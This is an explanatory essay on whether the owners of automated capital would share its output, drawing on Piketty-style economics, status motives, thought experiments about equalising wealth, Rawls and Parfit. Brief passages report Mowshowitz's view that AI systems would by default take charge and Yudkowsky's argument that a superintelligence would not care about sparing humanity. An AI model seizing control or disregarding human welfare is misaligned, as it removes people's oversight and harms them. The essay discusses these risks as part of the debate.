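# Would the rich share the abundance of full automation? Status motives and the future distribution of power

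## Why the question arises: automation, ownership and goods that stay scarce

Full automation is a state of the economy in which machines can do all or nearly all work, so that human labour earns little. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often discuss it together with post-scarcity, a condition in which ordinary material goods are so cheap to make that everyone could have plenty. But machines have owners, and if machines produce nearly everything, their owners receive nearly all the income. Those owners might keep everyone else in comfort and hardly notice the expense. Whether they would depends on their motives as much as on economics, and people disagree about what to expect. Some think a little generosity from the owners would do a great deal for everyone else, while others think the people at the top will want somebody beneath them.

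### How wages spread income

Most people own little that produces an income, but nearly every adult can sell their labour. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put wages' share of the economy at about 60 per cent, a figure that has held roughly steady for a very long time. The rest, which economists call the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, land, buildings and companies.

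Ownership is much more concentrated than pay. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). For the United States, *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives a Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For publicly traded shares it estimates well over 0.9, with the wealthiest 1 per cent of households holding 54 per cent of the shares and the bottom half holding 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If they could no longer earn money by working, they would depend on what others chose to give them or what a government collected on their behalf.

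### From hammers and hands to robots

Trammell and Patel's essay revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow across generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because capital and labour have been complements, meaning that each is more useful when there is more of the other. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so when wealthy people accumulate hammers, the return on each hammer falls and the wages of people who can use them rise. This has limited how much saving by the rich increases inequality. The essay compares the wealthy to the owners of oases in a desert. Each owner gains by digging a new well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses and their combined income falls.

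How far this holds depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily firms switch between machines and workers when relative prices change. In the standard model with a constant σ, the ratio of capital income to wage income moves in proportion to $(K/L)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$, where *K* is the stock of machines and *L* the number of workers. As machines per worker increase, this ratio falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. For example, each doubling of machines per worker halves the ratio when σ is one half and raises it by about 41 per cent when σ is two. A review of 2,419 estimates, which Trammell and Patel cite, finds robustly that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States.

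Trammell and Patel expect AI and robotics to carry the economy past that threshold. Robots that need no workers beside them stay useful however many there are, so capital's share of income rises towards 1. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for American incomes would then rise to about 0.75, the current figure for wealth. But poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, and a modest house in Kansas City, unlike company shares, contributes nothing to an automated economy. They therefore suggest a figure of about 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

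Inequality would settle there only if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and they expect neither. Small differences in growth compound. If two equal fortunes grow at 10 and 8 per cent a year, the first is about six times the second after a century. Large investors can also buy into young private companies that are closed to the public, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. New founders now change who is richest, but they would stop doing so once machines that somebody already owns do the work of entrepreneurs. Over time nearly everything would belong to those who started out richest, saved most, took the right amount of risk and bound their heirs to the same habits. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment that makes underused labour more productive.

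None of this requires wages to fall, because Trammell and Patel's prediction is about shares, not the level of pay. They use "full automation" to mean that capital is abundant and machines could make every good or a close substitute for it. People might still work, even at very high pay. They propose a steep, progressive and worldwide tax on capital, which they call essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, "assuming the rich do not become unprecedentedly philanthropic". They do not discuss that assumption, which is the one in dispute here.

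Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100 per cent. Unless machines replace people perfectly at every task, it gets there only if the return on one more machine always exceeds the return savers demand for waiting plus the machine's annual depreciation, however much capital has accumulated. Rapid progress raises the required return because it makes machines obsolete sooner. If depreciation is 30 per cent and savers want 3 per cent, the return must stay above 33 per cent. Accumulation might therefore stop with capital taking 70 or 80 per cent of income. Albrecht adds that while production still needs workers, a tax on capital would fall largely on their wages, because savers would respond by building less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi), in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes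 the premises, several of them unstated: that humans stay in control, that they and not AI systems own most of the capital, that they can still make sensible decisions among far cleverer minds, and that the law protects property at any scale. Even if Albrecht is right that capital's share stops short of 100 per cent, the question of sharing still arises, because owners who take three quarters of a vastly larger output would have the means to support everybody else.

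Mowshowitz's objection is more fundamental, and nobody in the debate about sharing has an answer to it. Participants instead assume that humans keep control of AI and that some people own or command it. Someone could command AI without owning it, as a head of government might direct machines that officially belong to the public. If AI systems themselves ended up in charge, which Mowshowitz presumes would happen by default, the motives of rich people would matter very little. Even if humans stayed in control, property rights might not survive the change.

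### What abundance cannot make plentiful

If machines made food, housing and transport almost free, some wants would still go unmet, as the economist John Maynard Keynes recognised in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing during a depression, he predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, and that humanity might by then have solved, or nearly solved, its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence. He divided needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of those around them; a hungry person wants dinner whether or not the neighbours have eaten. They feel relative needs only if satisfying them lifts them above others. Someone who wants the grandest house in the street, for example, will no longer be satisfied if a neighbour builds a grander one.

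Keynes thought that absolute needs have a ceiling, perhaps quite a near one, but that relative needs may have none, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they". He still based his forecast on absolute needs and hardly returned to relative ones. He did expect many people to go on blindly pursuing wealth and always putting off enjoyment, but he supposed that everyone else would simply stop applauding them. That seems too relaxed given Trammell and Patel's argument that the people who save almost everything end up owning almost everything.

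The British economist Fred Hirsch generalized the point, arguing in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* (1976) that growth cannot satisfy desires for social distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. He separated a material economy, where output per hour of work can keep rising, from a positional economy of things that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that crowding spoils. *Social Limits to Growth* (Lucas and Jackson, 2017) gives the examples of an apple and a university degree. An apple is a material good, and it tastes the same however many other people are eating apples. A degree is partly a positional good, because it no longer sets its holder apart once everyone has one.

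Hirsch never defined "positional good" precisely, and later writers have used the term in several ways. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, recovers his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all, at least without a loss of quality. These include Old Master paintings, which nobody can produce more of; status symbols, which confer less status as they spread; and undiscovered holiday resorts, which get worse as people discover them, even if none of those people cares about status. In the narrower sense relevant to status motives, a positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have.

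Hirsch's broader sense still matters because fixed supply produces competition even without vanity. If there are ten houses on the seafront, they go to the ten highest bidders, and doubling everybody's money does not change who lives there. An owner who simply likes the sea therefore has a reason to care how rich other people are, so guarding a lead over others does not show that a rich person enjoys being ahead.

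Human work might itself be one of the goods that stay scarce. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, models a case where machine-made goods can give a person up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made ones, such as live concerts, at most one. As machine-made goods multiply and human labour does not, one more machine-made good becomes worth almost nothing, and the share of spending that goes to human work rises towards 100 per cent. Wages would then still spread income, and the generosity of owners would matter much less. Trammell doubts this will happen, because other scarce things would compete for the same money, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts, newly invented goods and what he calls contest goods. The value of contest goods, like weapons, lawyers and marketing, depends on how much of them a buyer's rivals use. Either outcome is possible, and Imas complained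 in the interview with Patel that nobody has data on what consumers would pay to keep a human involved.

### A minimum, equal shares and control

"Would the rich share?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether everyone would be guaranteed enough to live well, however much more the richest have. The second is whether shares of all resources would become more equal. The third is who would decide the laws and what the machines do.

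A guaranteed minimum would cost the owners far less than equal shares. Suppose the economy were a thousand times its present size, with the same population and nearly all the income going to a few owners. Dividing one per cent of output among everybody would give each person ten times today's average income, while equal shares would take almost everything the owners had. TheZvi favours the minimum, notes that a very small tax would pay for it, and does not mind if one person has a nice apartment and a million dollars while another has the Andromeda galaxy, provided that the first can enjoy the apartment in peace. According to TheZvi, Patel disagrees and finds it hard to justify heirs owning galaxies even if everyone else has an income of ten million dollars a year.

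Power can be concentrated even when incomes are equal. Trammell and Patel consider a state that owns all the capital and shares out the proceeds equally. Whoever ran that state would hold the power, so Trammell and Patel favour spreading ownership itself. TheZvi also accepts that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth turns into power. A separate argument is that people whose work nobody needs lose their bargaining power whatever the owners intend.

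### Wanting more, wanting rank, wanting power, and spite

An owner might refuse to share for any of several reasons, and different reasons would lead to different behaviour. Suppose an owner has 1,000 units of wealth, everyone else has 1 each, and a new machine could raise the others to 10 at no cost to the owner.

An owner who only wants more would not object to the machine but would resist paying for it. How strongly depends on whether their preferences are saturated, meaning that further resources would add almost nothing to how well their wants are met. Trammell suggests that anybody with warehouses full of cars and clothes who likes concerts even slightly would prefer one ticket to another doubling of everything else. But some aims, not all of them greedy, might absorb any fortune, such as extra years of life or, for certain utilitarians, the creation of happy artificial minds.

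The status motive is the desire to stand higher than others, and its two forms lead to different choices in this example. Under rank comparison, the owner cares about their place in the order and lets the machine run because they are still first. Under ratio comparison, the owner cares about having a thousand times what others have and objects because the machine would cut that to a hundred times.

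People who want power over others want their obedience or dependence, and this desire can look generous. An owner with this motive may be glad to feed everyone, as long as the owner can stop at any time. The owner would not want people to have the same 10 units as a legal right, because they could then ignore the owner's wishes.

Spite is a wish for others to be worse off for its own sake. It is easy to confuse with ratio comparison, because both kinds of owner might give up some of their own wealth to stop the machine. The two owners react differently if the machine also multiplies the owner's holdings by ten. The owner who compares ratios is content, because 10,000 against 10 is the same thousandfold lead as before, but the spiteful owner still minds that the others have 10.

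## Thought experiments about choosing to equalise resources

Owners' actions seldom reveal their motives. Someone who gives to the poor may pity them, want praise or fear a riot. A thought experiment can separate these motives by holding everything else fixed.

Suppose one person owns nearly everything and can press one of three buttons, marked "keep", "minimum" and "equalise". "Keep" changes nothing. "Minimum" gives everyone else enough to live well and leaves the owner with the rest. "Equalise" divides all resources equally among everyone, including the owner. Each button works immediately, the total amount of resources stays the same, and nobody can reward or punish the owner afterwards.

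Several writers have published thought experiments close to this choice. *Who Really Cares About Inequality?*, an essay from the anarchist think tank C4SS, describes a version with no transfer of resources. Everyone has a cheap *Star Trek* replicator, which turns energy into any object, and depends on nobody else for a living. The essay argues that such a world would have very little appeal for David Rockefeller or Bill Gates, because people who run hierarchies get their status from controlling other people's livelihoods.

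In other versions, the state or the AIs make the decision. Guthmann (2026), in *In Defense of ASI Socialism*, proposes that the state take long-term control of all capital just before anyone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), and then hand control to the ASI under a constitution that requires equal distribution. Guthmann would rather stop before that point and admits that the plan is half-baked. The state would act early because the first ASI might obey its owners, who could then use it for their own goals. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that very well-aligned AIs would level inequalities at once, or would let wealthy people enjoy their relative status for a generation or two so that they do not feel robbed. The delay would satisfy owners who care about their standing during their own lifetimes, but not those who want a dynasty.

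### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest variation is to keep the choice secret. If nobody will ever learn that there was a choice, pressing "equalise" cannot earn thanks or fame, so an owner who would still press it cares about other people or about doing right. One who would press it only in front of an audience wants credit, which is also a status motive, but one that favours generosity. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* argues that if humanity comes to occupy millions of galaxies, a vast number of future historians will study the few people alive today. An owner who believed this might expect giving everything away to bring more lasting renown than any fortune.

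Another version lets the owner share without giving anything up, as in the earlier example of a machine that raises everyone else from 1 unit to 10. A refusal then suggests that the owner cares about the ratio of their wealth to other people's, or is acting out of spite. This assumes that the owner already has secure title to seafront houses and other things in fixed supply, because newly rich neighbours might otherwise bid for them.

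In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes this attitude, in which someone better off wants the people below to stay there, as the reverse of envy. Rawls calls it spite when that person would deny others benefits he neither needs nor can use. This is broader than wishing others harm for its own sake, since it also covers an owner who only wants to preserve the ratio between what he has and what others have.

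The replicator story resembles the free version, but it both makes other people rich and ends their dependence on the owner. If Gates disliked that world, we could not tell whether he minded their wealth or their independence. We could separate the two motives by imagining replicators that he could switch off remotely. If he welcomed those but opposed ones he could not switch off, he would want power over people and would not mind how well they lived.

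Letting the owner stay slightly ahead separates the two forms of status motive. If everyone else receives 100,000 units and the owner keeps 200,000, an owner who cares only about rank loses nothing they value, because they are still first. An owner who cares about the ratio between their resources and other people's loses almost as much as under exact equality, because their lead shrinks from a factor of a trillion or more to a factor of two.

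Reversibility is harder to interpret. Suppose the owner would equalise resources only if they could take everything back. They may enjoy having others at their mercy, or they may worry that the plan will go wrong. A trial period would help to distinguish these motives. After twenty years without problems, a cautious owner should be willing to give up the right to reverse the decision, while one who wants to keep others dependent would look for reasons to extend the trial.

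Finally, equal wealth may not bring equal power. The owner could divide the machines' output equally but keep control of them, or could divide control as well. An owner who accepts equal incomes but refuses to share control may want power for its own sake, or may think that ten billion people would use it badly. The thought experiment cannot easily separate these motives, because most people who want power also believe they would use it well. A commenter raised the problem of control with Guthmann's proposal, objecting that equal shares handed out by an AI nobody can remove would be "enlightened despotism by an incontestable ruler". Guthmann conceded having used the word "socialism" loosely, but doubted that the plan was more authoritarian than letting wealth inequality grow to its limit. Another commenter mentioned a scheme that would give each person an equal share of the reachable universe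 and let them sell it. That would spread control at first, though it could concentrate again as people sold their shares.

### A numerical example

The following figures are an illustration, not a finding about real owners. The owner has 10<sup>15</sup> units and ten billion other people have 1 unit each. Write *x* for the owner's wealth and *y* for the average wealth of the others, and let the owner's satisfaction be

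$$U = \ln x + (w - a)\ln y$$

where *w* is how much the owner cares about other people and *a* is how much the owner dislikes their catching up. The natural logarithm, ln, makes every doubling of wealth equally valuable, whether from 1 unit to 2 or from a million to two million. The "minimum" button here gives away 1 per cent of the fortune.

| Button | Owner has | Each other person has | ln *x* | ln *y* |
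|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 34.54 | 0 |
| Minimum | 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | about 1,000 | 34.53 | 6.91 |
| Equalise | about 100,000 | about 100,000 | 11.51 | 11.51 |

An owner who gives away 1 per cent loses about 0.01 and gains 6.91 times (*w* − *a*), so the gift beats keeping everything if *w* − *a* exceeds about 0.0015. An owner who equalises loses 23.03 and gains 11.51 times (*w* − *a*), so equalising beats keeping everything only if *w* − *a* exceeds 2, which is more than a thousand times as much net goodwill. The owner prefers "equalise" to "minimum", the 1 per cent gift, only if *w* − *a* exceeds about 5, because the smaller gift already produces more than half of the benefit that ln *y* measures.

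If the owner can give any amount, the best share to give is close to (*w* − *a*)/(1 + *w* − *a*). When *w* − *a* is 0.01, the owner gives about 1 per cent, so a guaranteed minimum needs very little goodwill. When it is 2, the owner gives two thirds and still has five billion times as much as anyone else. Exact equality becomes the best choice only when *w* − *a* reaches ten billion, which means the owner counts each of the ten billion strangers as heavily as themselves.

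All this assumes that *w* is larger than *a*. If *a* is even slightly larger, the owner will give nothing away, however large the fortune, and will refuse to let others become richer even when it costs the owner nothing. Econlib, an economics website, discusses a person who would halve their own income to cut everyone else's to a tenth, a sacrifice that also appears in survey questions about relative income. In this model, a person would make that sacrifice only if *a* exceeded *w* by about 0.3.

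Rearranging the formula shows what *a* means:

$$U = (1-a)\ln x + a\ln(x/y) + w\ln y$$

When *a* is between 0 and 1, it is the share of the owner's interest in wealth that depends on the ratio of their wealth to other people's. An owner with *a* = 1 who doesn't care about others is indifferent to a machine that multiplies everyone's wealth by ten, including their own. If *a* were above 1, the same owner would destroy the machine out of spite.

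The results change if the owner cares about rank, so that a bonus, *r*, for being the richest person replaces the ratio term. The 1 per cent gift does not affect the bonus, so it is worth making whenever *w* exceeds 0.0015, however large *r* is. Equalising means losing *r* on top of the material loss, so it beats keeping everything only when *w* exceeds 2 + *r*/11.5. But an owner willing to accept the material loss could retain the bonus by keeping 200,000 units instead of 100,000, and each other person would have only one hundred-thousandth of a unit less. Love of rank therefore rules out little besides an exact tie, unless the owner fears that someone will overtake them later.

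Now suppose that the owner's preferences are saturated, so that anything above 50,000 units adds nothing to their comfort. None of the three buttons then involves a material loss, and the owner would lose only status by choosing equality. An owner who cares about rank and has any concern for others will give everyone at least the minimum, but will equalise only if 4.6*w* is greater than *r*, because the minimum already brings 6.9*w* of the 11.5*w* that equality would bring and leaves the owner in first place. An owner who compares ratios loses some status even by giving the minimum. Giving it is still worthwhile if *w* is just above *a*, but equalising is better only if *w* is more than about six times *a*, because it removes a remaining lead worth 27.6*a* for a further benefit worth 4.6*w*. Saturation therefore removes the ordinary reason for refusing to share, but the owner's choice still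 depends on how they feel about other people.

The logarithm also affects these results, because it implies that losing 1 per cent hurts equally at every level of wealth and that the first gifts to very poor people do far more good than later ones. If everyone already had 1,000 units, a second gift of the same size would only double their wealth, and the owner would need about ten times as much net goodwill to make it. An owner whose aim could use every unit, such as filling galaxies with happy minds, would give away much less.

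### Which button would be right?

"Keep" appeals to a self-interested owner partly because they know they are the owner. Rawls removes that knowledge by imagining people who choose their society's principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides each person's place in society, their talents and the odds of ending up in any position. Nobody there can expect more than an equal share or has a reason to accept less, so they begin with equal division. They then allow inequalities that leave everyone better off than equality would, and because equality is the starting point, "those who benefit least have, so to speak, a veto".

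In the button case the total is fixed and nobody else gains from the owner's being richer, so people behind the veil would choose "equalise". Rawls accepts this, writing that if the stock of goods really were given, it would be correct to think that justice requires equal shares. A Rawlsian case for leaving the owner rich must therefore rest on production. Inequality can help the poorest if people work or invest less when shares are equal. With the figures above, though, equalising would have to destroy about 99 per cent of all wealth before the worst-off did better under "minimum". Guthmann similarly argues that an economy run by superintelligence could be 1 per cent as efficient as a capitalist one and still support everybody very well. If machines both do the work and decide what to build, the usual argument for rewarding owners is much weaker.

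The case for going from a guaranteed minimum to equality is weaker than the case for going from nothing to a minimum. Rawls defends his principles partly through the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst outcome. Here the worst outcomes are 1 unit, about 1,000 and about 100,000, so the rule favours equality. But he thinks the rule makes sense only when people have no reliable idea of the odds, care very little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and face alternatives that include outcomes they could hardly accept. If 1,000 units is enough for a good life, the "minimum" button removes the unacceptable outcome, and someone behind the veil might not much mind whether the owner pressed that button or the one for equality.

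Econlib argues against maximin, the rule of ranking societies only by their poorest member, with a choice between two worlds. In the first, everybody enjoys *Star Trek* abundance except one person in terrible poverty. In the second, everyone is equally poor, at a level just above that person's. Maximin favours the second world, and Econlib calls that choice petty, like giving up income to stay ahead of the neighbours. The example does count against maximin, but the charge of pettiness is wrong because Rawls stipulates that the people behind the veil of ignorance feel no envy. They are protecting themselves against being the unlucky one. Rawls's own conditions for using maximin also aren't met here, since people in near-poverty would care a great deal about gains above the minimum. And the first world is so rich that it could rescue its one poor inhabitant at negligible cost, which is what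 a guaranteed minimum is for.

Rawls also has an answer to competition for status. If respect depended on relative income, one person's gain would be another's loss, and people behind the veil would not want to be set against each other. They would base respect on equal rights and citizenship, which everyone can have in full. Rawls expects envy to fade in such a society, and the wish to hold others down probably to fade with it. His answer is hard to apply to an owner of nearly everything. He was describing a society with just institutions and, he assumed, moderate gaps in wealth. He accepted that a gap could be wide enough to wound people's self-respect and make their envy excusable, and after the 1 per cent gift the owner still has about a trillion times as much as anyone else. Equal citizenship would also exist only if the owner, who controls the machines, chose to respect it.

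A fourth button destroys the owner's surplus, so that everyone has 1 unit and nobody gains. This case raises what Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, calls the levelling-down objection. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that the button makes the world better in one way. By the same reasoning, blinding everyone who can see would be better in one way, even if it did nothing for people who are already blind. Many find this absurd. Egalitarians can reply that they also value other things, and that the destruction would be worse all things considered. Parfit (2012) rejects that reply, because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts count in favour of an outcome. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* maintains that egalitarians can resist the objection, so it remains disputed.

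The objection concerns the reason for pressing "equalise", not whether to press it, since pressing it makes ten billion people much richer. Someone who sees nothing good in the fourth button may still press "equalise" to help those who have least, a concern that Parfit offers as an alternative to valuing equality. Others believe that fairness requires equal shares when somebody is distributing goods, but do not believe that inequality is bad wherever it occurs. They can also reject the fourth button.

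Power complicates this because, as Parfit notes, inequality can put some people in the power of others. If the owner's fortune let them dominate everyone, destroying it would benefit the rest even though they received nothing. To exclude such effects, Parfit imagines a "Divided World" of two populations, each unaware that the other exists. He compares a version in which half of all people are at 100 and half at 200 with one in which everyone is at 140. In the unequal version, nobody can envy, despise or rule anyone in the other half. Someone who sees nothing regrettable in that inequality, but objects to one owner having everything, is probably objecting to the effects of inequality on people. Secure rights and limits on the owner's power might then satisfy them as well as equal shares would.

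Owners may answer that the fortune is theirs. Parfit considers goods that simply appear, like manna from heaven, and writes that "the fact that the manna fell on you does not make it yours". He then asks whether this changes if people get richer through better soil, greater talent or harder work, and allows that one might accept their claim at any of these points. Wealth from machines that run themselves looks more like manna than wages do, although somebody had to build or buy the first machines. Even if the owner has no good claim, the shares need not be equal. A utilitarian would give the resources to whoever would benefit most, which leads to equal shares in the example only because everyone there benefits from wealth in the same way.

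People might also keep comparing themselves with each other if wealth were equal. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people judge how well they do something by how well others do it. He imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 basketball shots in 150 tries and whose neighbours sink only one. The man thinks he is very good until a professional arrives. On this view, self-esteem depends on what sets a person apart, so if wealth no longer did so, people would compare looks, intelligence or athletic skill instead. An owner who pressed "equalise" would therefore lose a source of self-esteem that nobody else would gain.

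*The Problem of Self-Esteem* (2019), an essay on a philosophy blog, sets out Andrew Mason's reply. Some activities have their own standards, so a boat-builder can judge a boat by whether it floats. People can also take pride in doing their best, for example at golf, even if they play far worse than Tiger Woods. Nozick had anticipated this second point, suggesting that praising people for fulfilling their potential compares them with others who fulfil less of theirs. Mason answers that if comparison were the only test, nobody could tell whether a person had developed their talents further than others or had merely started with more. Mason seems right that self-esteem need not depend on comparison, but it may still do so for a person who has spent a lifetime accumulating wealth.

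Nozick's remedy was a society with many scales of value, so that more people could do well on one that others also respect. According to the essay, an economy without work might provide this better than the labour market, which pushes people into jobs that do not suit them and pays nothing for some skills. Such variety might also make it easier for the owner to equalise resources, since the owner could hope to be first at something else.

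### Why imagined answers may not predict conduct

Rawls warned against treating the choice behind the veil of ignorance as a forecast of what real people would do. The people making that choice are theoretical figures whose motives he specifies. Unlike real people, they don't know their own situation and so can't exploit it. He wrote that how well human beings can adopt this impartial standpoint is a separate question.

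Asking people to imagine being the owner brings in more realistic motives, but they can still tell an interviewer "equalise" without giving anything up. Most people like to think of themselves as generous, and this answer lets them do so. The imagined fortune is also a windfall, whereas real owners usually believe they earned theirs and may feel that equalising would take away something they deserve.

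The people who give these answers are also unlikely to become the owner. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to accumulate with those who save most and give away least, so anyone inclined to press "equalise" would probably have given away much of their money long before they could own nearly everything. Even if most ordinary people surveyed said they would share, their answers could therefore be a poor guide to what the eventual owner would choose.

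Real owners also decide how much to give every year, rather than once with a clear result. Doing nothing has the same effect as pressing "keep", and they can always plan to be generous later. They may have rivals who would use anything they gave up against them. But the thought experiments can also understate people's generosity, because someone who has never been rich may overestimate how long they would go on wanting more.

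Rawls suggests testing people's sincerity by seeing whether they apply a principle in cases where they would lose by it. We could ask someone who says that the owner should equalise why they do not divide their own savings among everyone poorer. The comparison is not quite fair, because a person who shared 50,000 dollars equally among eight billion people would ruin themselves and give each of the others far less than a cent. The owner in the thought experiment can make everyone else a thousand times richer by giving up 1 per cent of their fortune, a choice that hardly anyone has ever had to make.

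## The view that a little generosity would be enough

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that people who own nothing could safely rely on the rich to give the little that a guaranteed minimum requires. His comic essay of January 2026, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass" once AI makes their labour worthless. He expects AI either to kill everyone or to bring plenty for all, with only a "tiny shoreline" of outcomes in between where a few oligarchs capture everything. Even then, he says, his readers will be fine, because Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, and at worst they will each own a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

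Alexander decided he had got the tone wrong and restated the argument plainly in *Open Thread 415*. If AI does not transform the economy, people can still earn a living. If it does, the economy might grow 100-fold, which he compares to the Industrial Revolution, or a million-fold, as people colonise the solar system. After 100-fold growth, $25,000 in shares would become $2.5 million. To keep people who own nothing as well off as they are today, others would have to pass on 1 per cent of all wealth after 100-fold growth, or 0.0001 per cent after million-fold growth. Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government. Many people who are getting rich from AI also say they want to give, so Alexander expects them and governments to reach the target.

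Growth on this scale looks physically possible. In a podcast interview with Wiblin, Carl Shulman calculates that capturing 5 to 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth would supply about a million watts per person, compared with a couple of thousand today. That could power 50,000 computers as efficient as a human brain, or 10,000 robots that each use as much energy as a human body. One per cent of that power would give everyone several times the energy they use now.

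### Checking the arithmetic

Alexander's percentages follow from the growth figures. One per cent of an economy 100 times larger equals everything the economy produces today, so sharing it equally would give each person today's average income. Replacing lost wages would cost less, because wages are about 60 per cent of income.

| Growth of the economy | Share needed to give everyone today's average income | Share needed to replace today's wages |
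|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 30% |
| 10-fold | 10% | 6% |
| 100-fold | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0.0001% | 0.00006% |

Alexander states the target as a share of wealth but compares it with shares of income. Under full automation this would make little difference, because 1 per cent of the wealth would bring in roughly 1 per cent of the income.

His comparison with present giving is too favourable. Much of the 2 per cent goes to churches and universities, and the 25 per cent is nearly all the tax American governments collect, including what they spend on roads and defence. But after million-fold growth, giving at even a thousandth of the present rate would provide 20 times what is needed.

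The calculation also depends on who is counted. Keeping everyone at today's standard of living would leave today's poor in poverty. The average American has about six times the world's average income, so raising everyone to that level would take about 6 per cent of output after 100-fold growth. The population could also grow. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander imagines artificial wombs and robot nannies that would let one person have a million children, and says that somebody would have to limit how many of them could claim an income.

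Foreigners may be hard to include even though the percentages are small. Longview, which advises philanthropists, estimates that keeping everyone out of extreme poverty for a year would cost $258 billion. That is about a quarter of 1 per cent of world output, less than Alexander's 1 per cent, yet the world's rich have not paid it. Governments in rich countries already spend far more than this on their own citizens, so Alexander's optimism is more plausible for Americans than for people in countries without AI companies.

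Alexander's tiny percentages hold only for goods that machines can multiply. He expects land on Earth and authentic old objects, whose supply is fixed, to "balloon in value". Suppose land rents stay at 5 per cent of all income and people without capital occupy half the land by value. Letting them stay rent-free would cost landowners 2.5 per cent of output however large the economy became, which is 25,000 times Alexander's figure for million-fold growth. That is still affordable, and many people could move somewhere cheaper.

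The transition may be the hardest part. When the economy has only doubled, replacing all wages would take 30 per cent of output, which is more than charity and government now redistribute together. Growing 100-fold takes 48 years at 10 per cent a year and less than seven at 100 per cent. Alexander accepts that workers in the first industries affected "may have a very bad time", that there might be very many of them, and that the bad period might outlast their savings. He advises people to have some savings ready.

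Public payments could cover this period if growth were fast enough. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which governments handle AI well. American voters create a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The dividend is tied to the supply of computing power, which would have to grow eightfold each year. The group hopes for this scenario but does not present it as a forecast.

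### One generous owner might be enough

Alexander's joke about Amodei contains a serious argument that most owners could be selfish as long as one who was rich enough gave generously, whether out of kindness or vanity. An owner with a tenth of the world's wealth who gave away a tenth of it would provide the full 1 per cent. After million-fold growth, someone with a hundred-thousandth of all wealth could provide for everyone by giving away a tenth, which would equal all the wealth that existed before the growth.

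The argument is strongest when there are many owners. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being generous enough, the chance that at least one will be is 99 per cent among 100 owners and 14 per cent among three. These figures assume that each owner's generosity is independent of the others', and 5 per cent may be too high if the heaviest savers end up owning the most.

Givers would also fall behind rivals who reinvested everything. This need not stop them from funding a guaranteed minimum, because the cost of a fixed standard of living stays the same while their fortunes grow. A giver whose fortune grew by 8 per cent a year after gifts could pay for the minimum more easily each year, even while falling further behind owners whose fortunes grew by 10 per cent. Land is again the exception, because richer rivals could outbid the giver for it.

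Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that having plenty doesn't necessarily make someone willing to give up even a tiny share of it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the AI's energy by about one part in two billion. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send you that.

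Yudkowsky was writing about AIs, and the comparison works less well for people. Sending $77 to everyone alive would cost Arnault more than $600 billion, over three times his fortune, so he has a good reason to refuse individual strangers. That doesn't mean he would let all of humanity starve to save $77. But Yudkowsky is right that a sacrifice being small matters only to someone who cares at least a little. An AI might not care at all, and some human owners might not either, but Alexander's argument requires only one owner who does.

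### Musk's prediction and Khosla's proviso

Some of the likely owners say that everyone will be rich. Elon Musk told *The Economist* in July that money would not matter by 2036 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He argued that people want money only to buy goods and services, and that robots and AI will make more of these than anyone could use. He expects falling prices to become the main economic problem.

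This is a prediction about production, and it does not explain how the goods would reach people who own no robots. Even if it came true, money would still be useful for buying seafront houses. Musk does support regular payments to everyone, which he calls "universal high income". *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) lists him and the investor Vinod Khosla among the supporters of a universal basic income, under which the government pays everyone cash. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots able to do essentially all human work.) The money would come mostly from taxes, so the scheme depends more on a government's ability to tax people like Musk than on his generosity.

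Khosla wrote that he would amend Musk's prediction to say that money won't matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Alexander also mentions government as an alternative to charity, and thinks it quite likely that voters would act. He suggests that they may oppose wealth taxes while they need capitalism for growth, but feel differently about "immortal unemployed plutocrats" ruling over them forever. High enough taxes would eventually make everyone equal, which goes well beyond a guaranteed minimum, but voters would have to keep control of the government after their labour had lost its value.

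### A thousandth of the resources, a thousandth of the life

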